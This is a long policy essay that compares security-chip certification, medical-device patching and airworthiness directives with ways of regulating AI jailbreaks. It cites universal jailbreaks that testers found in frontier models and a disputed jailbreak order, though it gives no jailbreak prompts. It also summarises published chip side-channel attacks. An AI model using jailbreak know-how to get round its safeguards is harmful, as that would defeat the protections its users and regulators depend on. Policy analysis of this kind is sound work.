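Even the strongest certificate means only that the attacks the laboratory identified would take more than a stated amount of effort. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains how laboratories measure that effort. They award points first for working out and demonstrating an attack, then for repeating it on another chip by following instructions.

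| Factor | Points for working out the attack | Points for repeating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip's design | 0 (public) to 9 (very closely guarded) | 0 to 5 |
| Access to chips | 0 (fewer than 10 needed) to 3 (more than 100) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several custom-built tools) | 0 to 8 |

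An attack can get up to 9 more points if the attacker would need special test chips that the manufacturer controls. The laboratory adds up the points for each attack, and a chip reaches the top level of resistance if every known attack scores at least 31. A laboratory can therefore break a chip and still pass it if the attack was hard enough. The manufacturer may challenge the points, and the certification body decides if the manufacturer and the laboratory can't agree.

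The EU's label for these certificates is less precise than the score. The "high" label covers the top three of five levels, the lowest of which requires only 21 points.

A chip's score can fall even if the chip doesn't change. Once the certification body treats a new type of attack as established, laboratories stop awarding points for the effort of inventing it. In a hypothetical case, the lowest-scoring attack on a new card scores 33, including 5 points for more than a month of work and 5 for an expert. Some years later, a competent technician can get the same attack working in under a week, which scores only 2 points for time and 2 for expertise. The total is now 27, and the card no longer meets the top level.

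Scoring the two stages separately would also make sense for jailbreaks. The 7 hours AISI's expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak would add points in the first column, while copying it after publication would add almost none in the second.

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. Laboratories must consider a catalogue of known types of attack. ENISA warns that the catalogue isn't exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new types, but three person-months leaves limited room for open-ended research.

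### ROCA: weak keys in tens of millions of devices

The first flaw, ROCA, was in how Infineon's software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the secret key. Infineon's library constructed its primes in a way that made them much easier to find.

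*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take one processor core at most 100 years, and 50 on average. An attacker who rented 1,000 cores could therefore expect to break one in about 18 days. The attacker would need only the public key, not access to the card.

The paper estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Every weak key has a pattern that an ordinary laptop can detect in microseconds. Attackers could use the pattern to pick out targets, but owners could also use it to find the keys they need to replace.

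According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the disclosure page of the researchers who found the flaw, other manufacturers had built Infineon's chips into login devices and computers, so the flaw affected their products too. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu were among the companies that released software updates.

Estonia had a harder problem because its citizens carried the affected chips in their national identity cards. *ROCA* (2017), a post on the technology blog anarc.at, recounts that the authorities blocked these cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new digital certificates for them nationwide. These certificates link a key to a person and are separate from the certificate a chip receives for passing its tests. Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft.

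Estonia acted without needing anyone to withdraw the chip's security certification. It controlled the system in which people used the cards, so it could make a stolen key useless by refusing to accept it, even after the cards had been issued.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

The second flaw was in the library's code for ECDSA, a common method of signing digital messages. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with a secret number, and the chip's electromagnetic signals revealed the variation. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) used these timing differences to extract a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device people plug into a computer to log in to their accounts.

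Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips and the vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels, plus nearly 30 smaller reviews after product changes. Many of these evaluations covered chips that already had certificates. The chip inside the YubiKey 5, for instance, received five certificates between 2014 and 2022.

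If 80 independent evaluations each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 missed it would be under 2% (0.95^80). So either each evaluation had less than a 5% chance, or the evaluations weren't independent. The second explanation is plausible, since laboratories can reuse earlier results and work from the same known attacks. Eighty evaluations that miss the same kinds of flaw may be little better than one. Similarly, a regulator learns less from 3,000 test prompts if they are variations on 30 ideas.

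Roche quotes an earlier paper in which other researchers considered this type of calculation safe because nobody had published an attack on it, which helps explain the blind spot. But he was surprised that such a sensitive operation didn't always take the same time, and a suspicious evaluator might have noticed this too. Turning that observation into a working attack was much harder and took him two years with long pauses, including one in 2023 when he thought he had given up for good.

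Under ENISA's scoring rules, the chips would probably have lost their top rating because of EUCLEAK. A rough count gives 13 to 16 points for working out the attack and 9 to 12 for repeating it. The total of 22 to 28 is below the 31-point threshold for that rating. This assumes one expert, public information, a few devices and specialised but commercially available equipment. If the certification body counted the equipment as custom-built, it would add 4 points, and the highest estimate would just pass the threshold, so the chips could keep their rating. Manufacturers and laboratories can disagree about such details, much as Anthropic and the government disagreed about the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

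Most users were in little danger. An attacker had to get hold of the device, open it and measure it for a few minutes, then repeat the measurements for each account's key. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 for the YubiKey, but was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a CVSS score of 4.9, which is medium severity. Although the flaw was serious enough to undermine a certificate, Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages, a much more common threat.

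### What happened to the devices and their certificates

Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about the flaw on 19 April 2024. On 6 May Yubico released firmware that replaced Infineon's library with its own, a change it had already been working on. Infineon told Roche on 26 July, 98 days after his first message, that it had a working patch. He published his findings on 3 September.

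The new firmware only helped people who bought a new YubiKey, because owners can't update the firmware on an old one. Roche writes that the library in the vast majority of these security chips can't be updated either, so they will remain vulnerable until someone replaces them. In the meantime, their owners can require a PIN, and websites can check a counter that helps reveal a cloned device.

Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but he declined because he could not properly check the fix without the source code. He left that check to the certification laboratories, which see the code. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group later reproduced the attack.

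The certificates lagged behind the repair. Roche's paper describes the YubiKey's chip family as still having active certificates at the highest level, although the two national agencies that certify such chips had known about the flaw for more than four months. As far as he knew, the patched library had not yet passed certification, so a customer who insisted on a certified version of Infineon's library would have had to take the flawed one.

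### Duties under the EU's new scheme

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules and has applied since 27 February 2025. A certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. Manufacturers may not assess their own products.

The manufacturer can request a review once its certificate has less than nine months left, or earlier if it changes the product or wants to confirm that an unchanged product resists current attacks. For an unchanged product, the laboratory that did the previous evaluation repeats the parts that new threats may have affected and reuses the rest. This makes reassessment cheaper, but the people looking for a flaw may be the ones who missed it last time.

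The certification body can also start a review if it has a good reason. National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates every year. If they chose at random, a product would have about an 18% chance of being checked during a five-year certificate. They choose partly by risk, so the chance should be higher for sensitive products.

A manufacturer that learns of a possible vulnerability must record it and analyse its impact. Where appropriate, the manufacturer calculates the attack's score and compares it with the level on the certificate. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity, the manufacturer must send a report to the certification body. The next steps depend on the result of the analysis.

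- A residual vulnerability is one that an attacker could exploit only with more effort than the certificate covers. The manufacturer must keep watching it in case circumstances change.
- If the vulnerability is not residual but the manufacturer can fix it, it proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If the vulnerability is not residual and the manufacturer cannot fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

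It is unclear how the last two rules would apply to a flaw like EUCLEAK, which Infineon could fix in new chips but not in most of the old ones. The manufacturer also does the first analysis, so it has the same incentive to understate a flaw as an AI developer that assesses jailbreaks of its own models. But the certification body can demand the information behind the analysis, and the national authority can investigate.

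The regulation sets few deadlines for any of this.

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Analyse a possible vulnerability | A period appropriate to how exploitable and critical it is |
| Report it to the certification body | "Without undue delay" |
| Propose and finish a fix | No fixed period |
| Correct a failure to follow these duties | At most 30 days, set by the certification body |
| Suspension of the certificate | At most 42 days, or one year in total with the national authority's approval |

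The regulation has a separate procedure for products that fail to meet its requirements in other ways, which gives the manufacturer at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The regulation expressly excludes vulnerabilities from this procedure. A manufacturer is therefore in breach if it ignores a newly discovered flaw, but not merely because the flaw exists.

The manufacturer must stop advertising a product as certified when its certificate is suspended or withdrawn. A suspended certificate formally remains valid, but the manufacturer must tell its customers why it was suspended. Neither suspension nor withdrawal switches off or recalls cards already in use, so someone else, such as the issuing bank or government, has to decide whether people can keep using them.

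A company that builds on a certified chip depends on the chip maker for information, so the EUCC requires manufacturers to warn holders of dependent certificates about possible vulnerabilities. An AI law could require the same of model developers, since a jailbreak of a model may also work on products that other companies build on it.

### Patches and the fast track

Under the EUCC, products sold as certified must be identical to the version the laboratory evaluated, which complicates patching. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, which amended the scheme in December 2025, gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change that should require re-evaluation. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, a security update that only reduces risk generally needs no new assessment.

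A manufacturer can avoid the delay for critical vulnerabilities by having its patching process evaluated along with the product, including how it develops patches and how the product installs them. If it later confirms a vulnerability with critical effects, it can release the patch at once but must submit it to the laboratory within five working days. The laboratory then re-evaluates the product while customers use the patch. If a previously undetected flaw has no critical effects, a patch that makes a major change must go through the ordinary review.

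A regulator could approve an AI developer's patching process in advance, let the developer block a severe jailbreak immediately, and have an outside tester check the result the following week. This approach would suit hosted AI models better than most chips, because the developer of a hosted model can always install the patch.

### The first two years

The EUCC is still too new to show how well scheduled renewals work. A five-year certificate issued when the scheme began in February 2025 would not expire until 2030, and laboratories could finish evaluations they had started under the older national schemes until February 2026. For now, evidence about repeated certification has to come from those older schemes, including the 80 or so evaluations that missed EUCLEAK. ENISA must publish which EUCC certificates are in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, so outsiders will be able to count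 how often certification bodies suspend or withdraw them.

The main change so far has been the December 2025 amendment. It clarified that when an unchanged product fails its reassessment, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. It also adopted the new version of the scoring rules, which ENISA (2025) now lists as applicable. That version was a modest revision that mostly clarified how to score access to closely guarded information.

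Under the amendment, evaluations and reassessments that start after the change normally have to follow the new documents, while those already under way can finish under the old ones. Certificates already issued stay in force until the next review. An AI law that adopted FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards could apply the same transition rules to each new version of the standard.

### What renewal can and can't find

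Reassessment is useful when attackers have improved in ways specialists already know about. According to ENISA's document, attacks using machine learning can defeat protections that withstand older statistical methods. A laboratory reassessing an old chip can try these newer attacks. If they succeed, the manufacturer may have to redesign the chip or accept a lower rating. Laboratories can also test for the EUCLEAK attack now that Roche has published it.

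But neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK was discovered through a scheduled renewal. Academic researchers found ROCA, and Roche found EUCLEAK in a project of his own. He notes that independent researchers have also found other vulnerabilities in thoroughly evaluated products. A regulator therefore can't rely on renewals to reveal a new kind of attack, and needs a way for outsiders to report one at any time. Renewals may still be useful, because flaws that a laboratory finds and the manufacturer quietly fixes don't become well known.

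Scheduled renewal is probably less useful for AI models than for chips, because people discover jailbreaks much faster than they discover attacks on chips. A specialist worked on EUCLEAK on and off for two years, while AISI often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. A list of known jailbreaks for a chatbot could be out of date within weeks, whereas a chip laboratory's list of known attacks stays reasonably current for a year.

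Hosted models are also cheaper to repair than chips. A chip manufacturer has good reason to test for months before a sale, since it may have to replace millions of cards if it misses a flaw. The developer of a hosted model can patch it for every user at once, so it can put more of its effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks after release. This supports lighter initial testing only if failures before a patch are tolerable, which they may not be for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

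Many chip attacks do limited damage because they require physical access. An attacker using EUCLEAK must obtain each device, whereas thousands of people can copy a published jailbreak and use it from anywhere. ROCA is closer to a jailbreak because it worked remotely, but the attacker still had to pay for a separate calculation to break each key.

Downloaded models look more like chips, since the developer can't force a patch onto copies people already have. But Estonia could protect its citizens by blocking the cards, because a stolen key is useful only if other people's systems accept it. A downloaded model can answer a dangerous question without relying on anyone else's system, so a regulator has no equivalent way to block it.

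## Medical devices and aircraft: approvals that survive a later-found flaw

A security chip can lose its certificate over a flaw that nobody knew about when the laboratory tested it. But when someone discovers a flaw in a medical device or an aircraft, US regulators usually leave the approval in place and require a fix. A medical device's manufacturer has to provide a patch, and how quickly depends on the danger to patients. For aircraft, the regulator orders a repair by a set deadline, and an airline that flies an unrepaired aircraft after that date breaks the law.

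### Two patch timetables for medical devices

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Under this section, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that seeks approval for a device with software and a possible internet connection must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also provide patches on two timetables:

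- For known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not critical, the company provides patches "on a reasonably justified regular cycle".
- For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, it provides them "as soon as possible out of cycle".

The law sets no number of days for either. Each company proposes its own regular cycle and justifies it in its plan. The FDA's February 2026 guidance treats risk as one of the main factors in setting the cycle's length. An internet-connected thermometer that only reports temperatures could have a longer cycle than a surgical robot, unless attackers could use the thermometer to reach more dangerous equipment on the same network. The FDA also recommends regular security tests after release, for example once a year, but a device doesn't lose its approval just because a test finds a flaw.

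A newly discovered threat can still keep the next product off the market. The FDA lets many devices onto the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In an example from the same guidance, a company applies to sell nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified threat. The FDA would probably reject the software if the company couldn't show that it was safe enough. The older device used for comparison would keep its approval.

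### Thirty days to warn customers and sixty to fix the flaw

The day counts come from the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA still uses it, with an added cover note about the quality rules that took effect in February 2026. The newer guidance on applications supplements the 2016 guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

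A manufacturer that learns of a flaw first assesses how easily someone could exploit it and how badly an attack could hurt a patient, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. It then has to classify the risk as controlled or uncontrolled, even in borderline cases. The FDA acknowledges that the probability of an attack is often very difficult to estimate. Without data, the manufacturer may assume that an attack is certain, though the FDA prefers a scoring system such as CVSS.

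If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw in a routine update without a special report to the FDA. If it is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix the flaw as quickly as possible and normally has to report it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious harm associated with the flaw.
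- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and plans a fix.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- It actively takes part in an organisation that shares information about vulnerabilities in medical devices.

A manufacturer can therefore avoid reporting a flaw only if it fixes it within 60 days. One that needs 75 days has to report the flaw, but missing the 60-day deadline doesn't in itself break the law. This gives companies a reason to work quickly, but it would work poorly for the most severe jailbreaks, because an AI regulator would want to hear about those within hours so that it could find out whether other developers' models have the same weakness.

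One of the FDA's examples is close to the March-to-July case. A device goes on sale with a flaw that security specialists know about but its manufacturer doesn't. When the manufacturer learns of it, the device still meets its specifications and nobody has been hurt, but the risk is uncontrolled and no patch exists. Within 30 days the manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control, and within 60 days it distributes a patch. The example includes no penalty for the manufacturer's failure to learn of the flaw sooner, even though specialists knew about it when the device was approved.

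If the manufacturer leaves an uncontrolled risk in place, however, the FDA may decide that the device violates the law and take enforcement action.

### The Abbott pacemakers

In August 2017, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers to patch their firmware, the software built into them (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Abbott had acquired the pacemakers when it bought St. Jude Medical that January. The recall was a software update, so patients did not need their pacemakers removed. The FDA approved the update and knew of no patients who had been harmed, according to HCPLive's *Abbott Issues Software Update Amid Risk of Pacemaker Hacking*.

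The security company MedSec had identified three flaws, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The worst, with a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10, could let an attacker within radio range send commands to a pacemaker. Another could let an attacker drain its battery. Both attacks required a high level of skill, and nobody had published code to carry them out. An outside security firm verified that the update worked, whereas AISI tried but failed to verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

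The update took about three minutes but required a visit to a health care provider, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). A failed update could erase a pacemaker's settings or, at worst, stop it from working altogether. Abbott's medical advisers therefore recommended that doctors and patients discuss the update at the next scheduled appointment and decide case by case. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, the advisers suggested updating at a facility that could provide temporary pacing if the update failed.

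*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had Abbott's pacemaker firmware update installed at their next clinic visit, and none of their pacemakers failed to pace. If the same share applied to all 465,000 devices, about 349,000 would still have had the old firmware after that visit. A deadline for Abbott to release the update would not have changed this, because the update was already available.

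The patch came roughly a year after researchers first raised concerns about the pacemakers, according to The Washington Times (2017). The company was quicker to fix its home monitor, a bedside transmitter that communicates with the implants. It fully released that fix on 9 January 2017, 137 days after an outside report about its products. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that US officials published their first advisory about the monitor the same day. Both repairs took much longer than 60 days, although the FDA only published its guidance four months after the outside report, and section 524B didn't exist yet.

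The FDA did find violations, but they concerned how the company had handled the problems. The FDA's April 2017 warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686*, covers the company's defibrillators and the home monitor, not the pacemakers. The company had commissioned a security assessment in 2014 but did not accurately include the findings in its risk ratings, which made several poorly controlled risks look acceptable. It had checked that the monitor's network ports opened for authorised connections, but not that they stayed closed to all others.

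The FDA also objected that the company had released the monitor's fix without confirming that it had fully investigated the cause, or that the fix worked and had no harmful side effects. An AI developer that rushed out a new classifier to meet a deadline could make the same mistake, so a law that sets a patch deadline should also require a minimum set of checks.

### How an airworthiness directive works

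The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. If someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to deal with it. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, the agency issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It doesn't have to show that the manufacturer made a mistake or that the original approval was wrong.

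The directive specifies what the aircraft's operators must inspect, repair or stop doing, and by when. Anyone who operates an aircraft that doesn't meet the directive commits a separate violation with every flight.

Suppose the FAA learns of a cracked part on 1 July and orders airlines to replace it by 15 July. One airline keeps flying, replaces the part on 14 July and never breaks the law. Another makes four flights with the old part on 16 July and commits four violations. The manufacturer's type certificate stays valid throughout. An AI law could work the same way. The discovery of a jailbreak would not put the developer in violation, but the developer would break the law if it missed the regulator's deadline for fixing it and kept offering the model.

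Anyone may propose a different repair or a later deadline than a directive requires, but can use it only if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough. Airlines can often get permission to fly an unrepaired aircraft to a repair facility.

### The Airbus A320: repair before the next flight

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots and briefly lost some altitude. The rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected that one of the flight control computers was the cause. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, says a software update had made this computer susceptible to the problem.

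EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November, and the FAA issued its own the same day, relying on EASA's findings. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights, without passengers, to move the aircraft to a place that could do the work.

The problem affected around 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to the industry news service ch-aviation. Airlines could fix newer aircraft within a few hours by going back to the earlier software, but older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, but only about 550 of them had a configuration that might need work. The FAA estimated that each would need three hours of labour, costing $255 plus any parts.

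The directive came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, but most repairs took hours. A shorter repair deadline would have done little to make passengers safer, because repairs were already required before the next flight. Faster diagnosis would have helped more. The same may be true of jailbreaks if a developer needs weeks to notice or confirm a report.

EASA later replaced the emergency order with its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which took effect on 22 July 2026 after a two-week public consultation in April. The new directive keeps the original repair but accepts other versions of the computer, including later ones. It also gives airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft. EASA could thus require the dangerous part to be dealt with before the next flight while allowing a week for the paperwork.

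### The MD-11: grounded before anyone knew the cause

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off in Louisville and crashed, killing all three people on board and 12 on the ground (*FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F*, aero.de, 2026). Airlines stopped flying the type on Boeing's recommendation, and the FAA then made the grounding compulsory (Broderick, *FAA Orders Immediate Inspections Of MD-11 Engine Pylons*).

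The FAA issued its first emergency directive on 8 November, four days after the crash. On 14 November it extended the ban to the MD-10 and DC-10 because the structure that attaches their engines has a similar design. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which applied to 167 US aircraft, describes both orders.

Nobody yet knew why the engine had come off. The directive prohibited further flights until the operator had inspected the aircraft and made any necessary repairs "using a method approved by" a named FAA office. It did not describe a method, so operators had to keep their aircraft on the ground until the FAA approved one. They needed special approval even to fly an aircraft to a repair site. The FAA issued the directive without the usual public consultation because of the danger, but invited comments afterwards.

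Investigators later traced the accident to a broken bearing. The grounding hurt FedEx's results for the quarter that ended in May 2026, but by late June FedEx was using the aircraft again, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that FedEx plans to retire its MD-11s by 2032. An aircraft that the FAA had grounded for months could therefore return to service for several more years under its original type certificate.

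### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

| | Medical devices | Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the deadline? | The manufacturer proposes a patch cycle and the FDA reviews it. The FDA also recommends 30 and 60 days for uncontrolled risks | The aviation regulator, separately for each flaw |
| How does it depend on the danger? | Regular cycle for lesser flaws, "as soon as possible" for critical ones | From a later date down to "before further flight" |
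| What may users do meanwhile? | Usually keep using the device, with temporary protections if necessary | Fly until the deadline. After it, only with permission, for example to reach a repair site |
| What if there is no fix? | Temporary protections. If the risk stays uncontrolled, the FDA may treat the device as illegal | The aircraft stays on the ground if the danger is serious enough |

What users may do with a flawed product depends on what they would lose without it. An airline can park an aircraft and send its cargo another way, but a patient may not survive without a pacemaker. When Abbott updated its defibrillators in 2018, some could not accept the new software. Patients with those devices could have radio communication switched off instead, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. This would remove a convenient feature without disabling the defibrillator's life-saving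 function.

Most users of an AI model are closer to the airline's position, because they can switch to another model for a few days. Being able to disable one feature would still be useful. If a jailbreak worked only in long hacking tasks, a regulator could order the developer to suspend those tasks and leave everything else running.

An airworthiness directive gives an airline an exact deadline to address a flaw, whereas section 524B, like the Cyber Resilience Act, leaves a company unsure how long it has. But setting exact deadlines requires a regulator that can examine each flaw and choose a suitable date.

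### An AI regulator would need the FAA's expertise

The FAA could ground the MD-11 within four days because it already had engineers, a list of aircraft owners and an office that could approve repairs. For the A320, it could also rely on EASA's work instead of repeating the investigation. AI oversight has only parts of such a system. AISI and CAISI have people who can test a jailbreak, but this does not give them the power to order a repair. The European Commission has a similar power over the most capable models but little experience using it.

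Like the MD-11 directive, the June order against Fable 5 was issued quickly and without an agreed repair. But the FAA publicly identified the accident that prompted its order, the unsafe condition and the office that would approve a solution. Anthropic's side says the government did not describe the threat when it asked for the model's withdrawal. An AI directive should at least specify which flaw the developer has to fix and who will decide whether the fix is good enough.

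The regulator would also need to be selective, since grounding a model over every universal jailbreak could have kept even GPT-5.6 off the market. A directive would make more sense when a jailbreak lets users get serious help with severe harm and the developer isn't fixing it quickly enough on its own.

### A jailbreaker can read the directive

Publishing a notice about an unfixed jailbreak could help attackers, whereas publishing an airworthiness directive doesn't make a bearing more likely to break. The pacemaker case is a better comparison because attackers could also read CISA's advisory. However, they would have had to get close to each patient, while a jailbreaker can work remotely.

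An AI regulator could therefore send the directive privately at first and publish it later. The FAA sends emergency directives to aircraft owners before it publishes them in the Federal Register, where the A320 directive appeared 38 days later. The FAA does this for speed, not secrecy, but the practice shows that an order can take effect before the public version appears. However, outsiders can't judge a secret order while it is in force, which would be a serious problem if they suspected the government of other motives.

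Attackers also make the repair harder to specify. EASA could list the part numbers of the faulty A320 computer and its acceptable replacements, and an airline complied by installing one of those replacements. An AI directive couldn't name a safe part, so it would have to require a result, such as blocking the jailbreak technique and its close variants.

### Hosted models can have much shorter deadlines

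Aviation regulators address their directives mainly to airlines because airlines have the aircraft. Abbott depended on doctors and patients to install its patch. But a single order to a hosted model's developer can protect every user. Sixty days would be far too long for a severe jailbreak of such a model, since OpenAI took at most 36 days to fix everything its private testers found before GPT-5.6's release.

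A regulator could set separate deadlines for temporary protection and a proper repair. For example, it could give a developer 12 hours to restrict the affected feature and 14 days to build and test a better classifier. The developer would break the law if it still offered the feature to everyone in hour 13, but not if it restored it on day 14 with a fix the regulator had accepted.

Returning to earlier software, the quick fix for the A320, would work for only some jailbreaks. If a classifier update had introduced the weakness, the developer could restore the old classifier within hours. In the March-to-July example, the developer changed nothing, so there is no safer earlier version to restore.

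A faulty patch would usually do less damage to a hosted model than to a pacemaker. If a new classifier blocked too many harmless requests, the developer could withdraw it the same day, so there is less reason to let each user decide whether to accept the patch. Patching a model that hospitals or emergency services rely on would still require some caution.

The aviation system is a poor fit for downloaded models. The FAA can send an order to the registered owners of 167 cargo planes, and those owners want their planes to be safe. An AI regulator has no list of the people who downloaded a model, and some of them want to misuse it. The regulator could still order companies that host the model for others to patch it or stop offering it by a deadline, and treat each day they offer the unpatched model after that as a separate violation.

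## Should a later-discovered attack count as a violation?

Lawmakers could treat jailbreaks the way aviation regulators treat unsafe parts, so that a developer breaks the law only if it misses the deadline for a fix. That is one of four possible rules:

- Under a permanent limit, the model must stay within its robustness limit against every attack for as long as the developer offers it.
- Under an approval-day test, the model complies if it withstood the attacks that specialists knew about on the day of its approval.
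- Under a duty to fix, the discovery of a jailbreak is not a violation, but a late or failed fix is.
- Under a power to order, an authority may require action without finding that anyone broke the law.

A law can combine several of these approaches. The Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, includes a test for known flaws at approval, a duty to fix flaws and, in Article 57, a power for authorities to order action.

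### A permanent limit

A jailbreak in July does people the same harm whether or not the model passed a test in March. The developer chose to release the model, earns the revenue and can do more than anyone else to strengthen its safeguards. Fining the developer for every successful jailbreak would give it a reason to keep improving those safeguards after approval. It would also simplify the regulator's job, because the regulator would only have to show that the jailbreak works, not what the developer knew or when.

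If a later-discovered attack counted as a violation, no developer could comply for long. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The rule therefore couldn't separate careful developers from careless ones, and the regulator would have to choose whom to punish. After the Fable 5 dispute, many people would suspect political motives behind that choice.

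The fines could even discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks. Suppose the fine is $10 million and there is a 30% chance that an outsider will find and report a particular jailbreak. A developer that doesn't know about the jailbreak faces an expected fine of $3 million, while one that finds and reports it pays $10 million. Lawmakers could waive the fine for jailbreaks that a developer reports and repairs itself, but the rule would then be close to a duty to fix.

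A permanent limit would be more realistic if it set a minimum effort for a successful attack, such as 40 hours of expert work, but a single published technique could still put the developer in breach overnight.

### An approval-day test

With an approval-day test, a developer can find out before release whether it complies, and nobody punishes it for failing to predict an attack that no specialist had thought of. The regulator can repeat the test if anyone disputes the result.

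However, a fixed list of attacks is easy to game. A developer can train its classifiers on the listed attacks and still have weak safeguards against others, as happened with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. After approval, the developer would have no legal reason to search for new jailbreaks or fix those that others report. It could also prefer to keep an old model on sale, because a new one would have to withstand every attack discovered since the old one was approved.

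Lawmakers would have to specify who must know about an attack for it to count. If only public attacks count, developers benefit from secrecy agreements that keep jailbreaks out of the test. Attacks discovered a few days before release are also hard to classify. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that, for ordinary software, the European Commission's July guidance lets a manufacturer that finds an exploitable flaw shortly before release weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule. The manufacturer must base that decision on risk.

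### A duty to fix

A duty to fix requires only what the developer can do, which is to read its reports, investigate them and build a patch. It doesn't require the developer to block a technique that nobody has invented. A developer that searches hard for jailbreaks also benefits, because it finds them before attackers use them and isn't fined for each one.

The duty depends on the developer admitting that it knows about a jailbreak, which fear of lawsuits may make it reluctant to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. The testimony is decent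 evidence that developers care about liability, but it doesn't show that any of them has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by starting the deadline when a report reaches an independent clearinghouse, so the developer can't deny having received it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider extra damages. A developer that loses a lawsuit over harm it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose would pay them on top of the victim's compensation. Not knowing about a harm would then cost a developer more than knowing about it, at least in cases that reach a court.

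A duty to fix can also be too lenient on developers with poor safeguards. Suppose outsiders report 20 severe jailbreaks a year in one model, at random times, and the developer patches each one in 13 days. Under a 14-day deadline, the developer never breaks the law, although at least one severe jailbreak is open about half the time. The law would also need a minimum standard at release, so that developers can't rely on fast patching instead of good safeguards.

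### A power to order

A power like the one in Article 57 lets an authority act while people still disagree about how serious a jailbreak is and who is to blame. This is fairer to the developer in one respect, because the authority can issue the order without accusing the developer of anything.

The main danger is that orders could be arbitrary. A developer can't plan for an order if it doesn't know what would trigger one, and the lost revenue may hurt it more than a fine would. Developers may also report fewer jailbreaks if they learn that reporting one leads to a shutdown. And an order doesn't punish a developer for carelessness, so a law that relied on orders alone would give developers little reason to prepare.

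A rough calculation shows why suspension orders should be short. Suppose suspending a model costs its users and developer $10 million a day, and there is a 10% chance that a newly reported jailbreak would otherwise lead to $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, which justifies a suspension of up to ten days. To justify an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's, the authority would need better evidence of danger, which it would have had time to collect.

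### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

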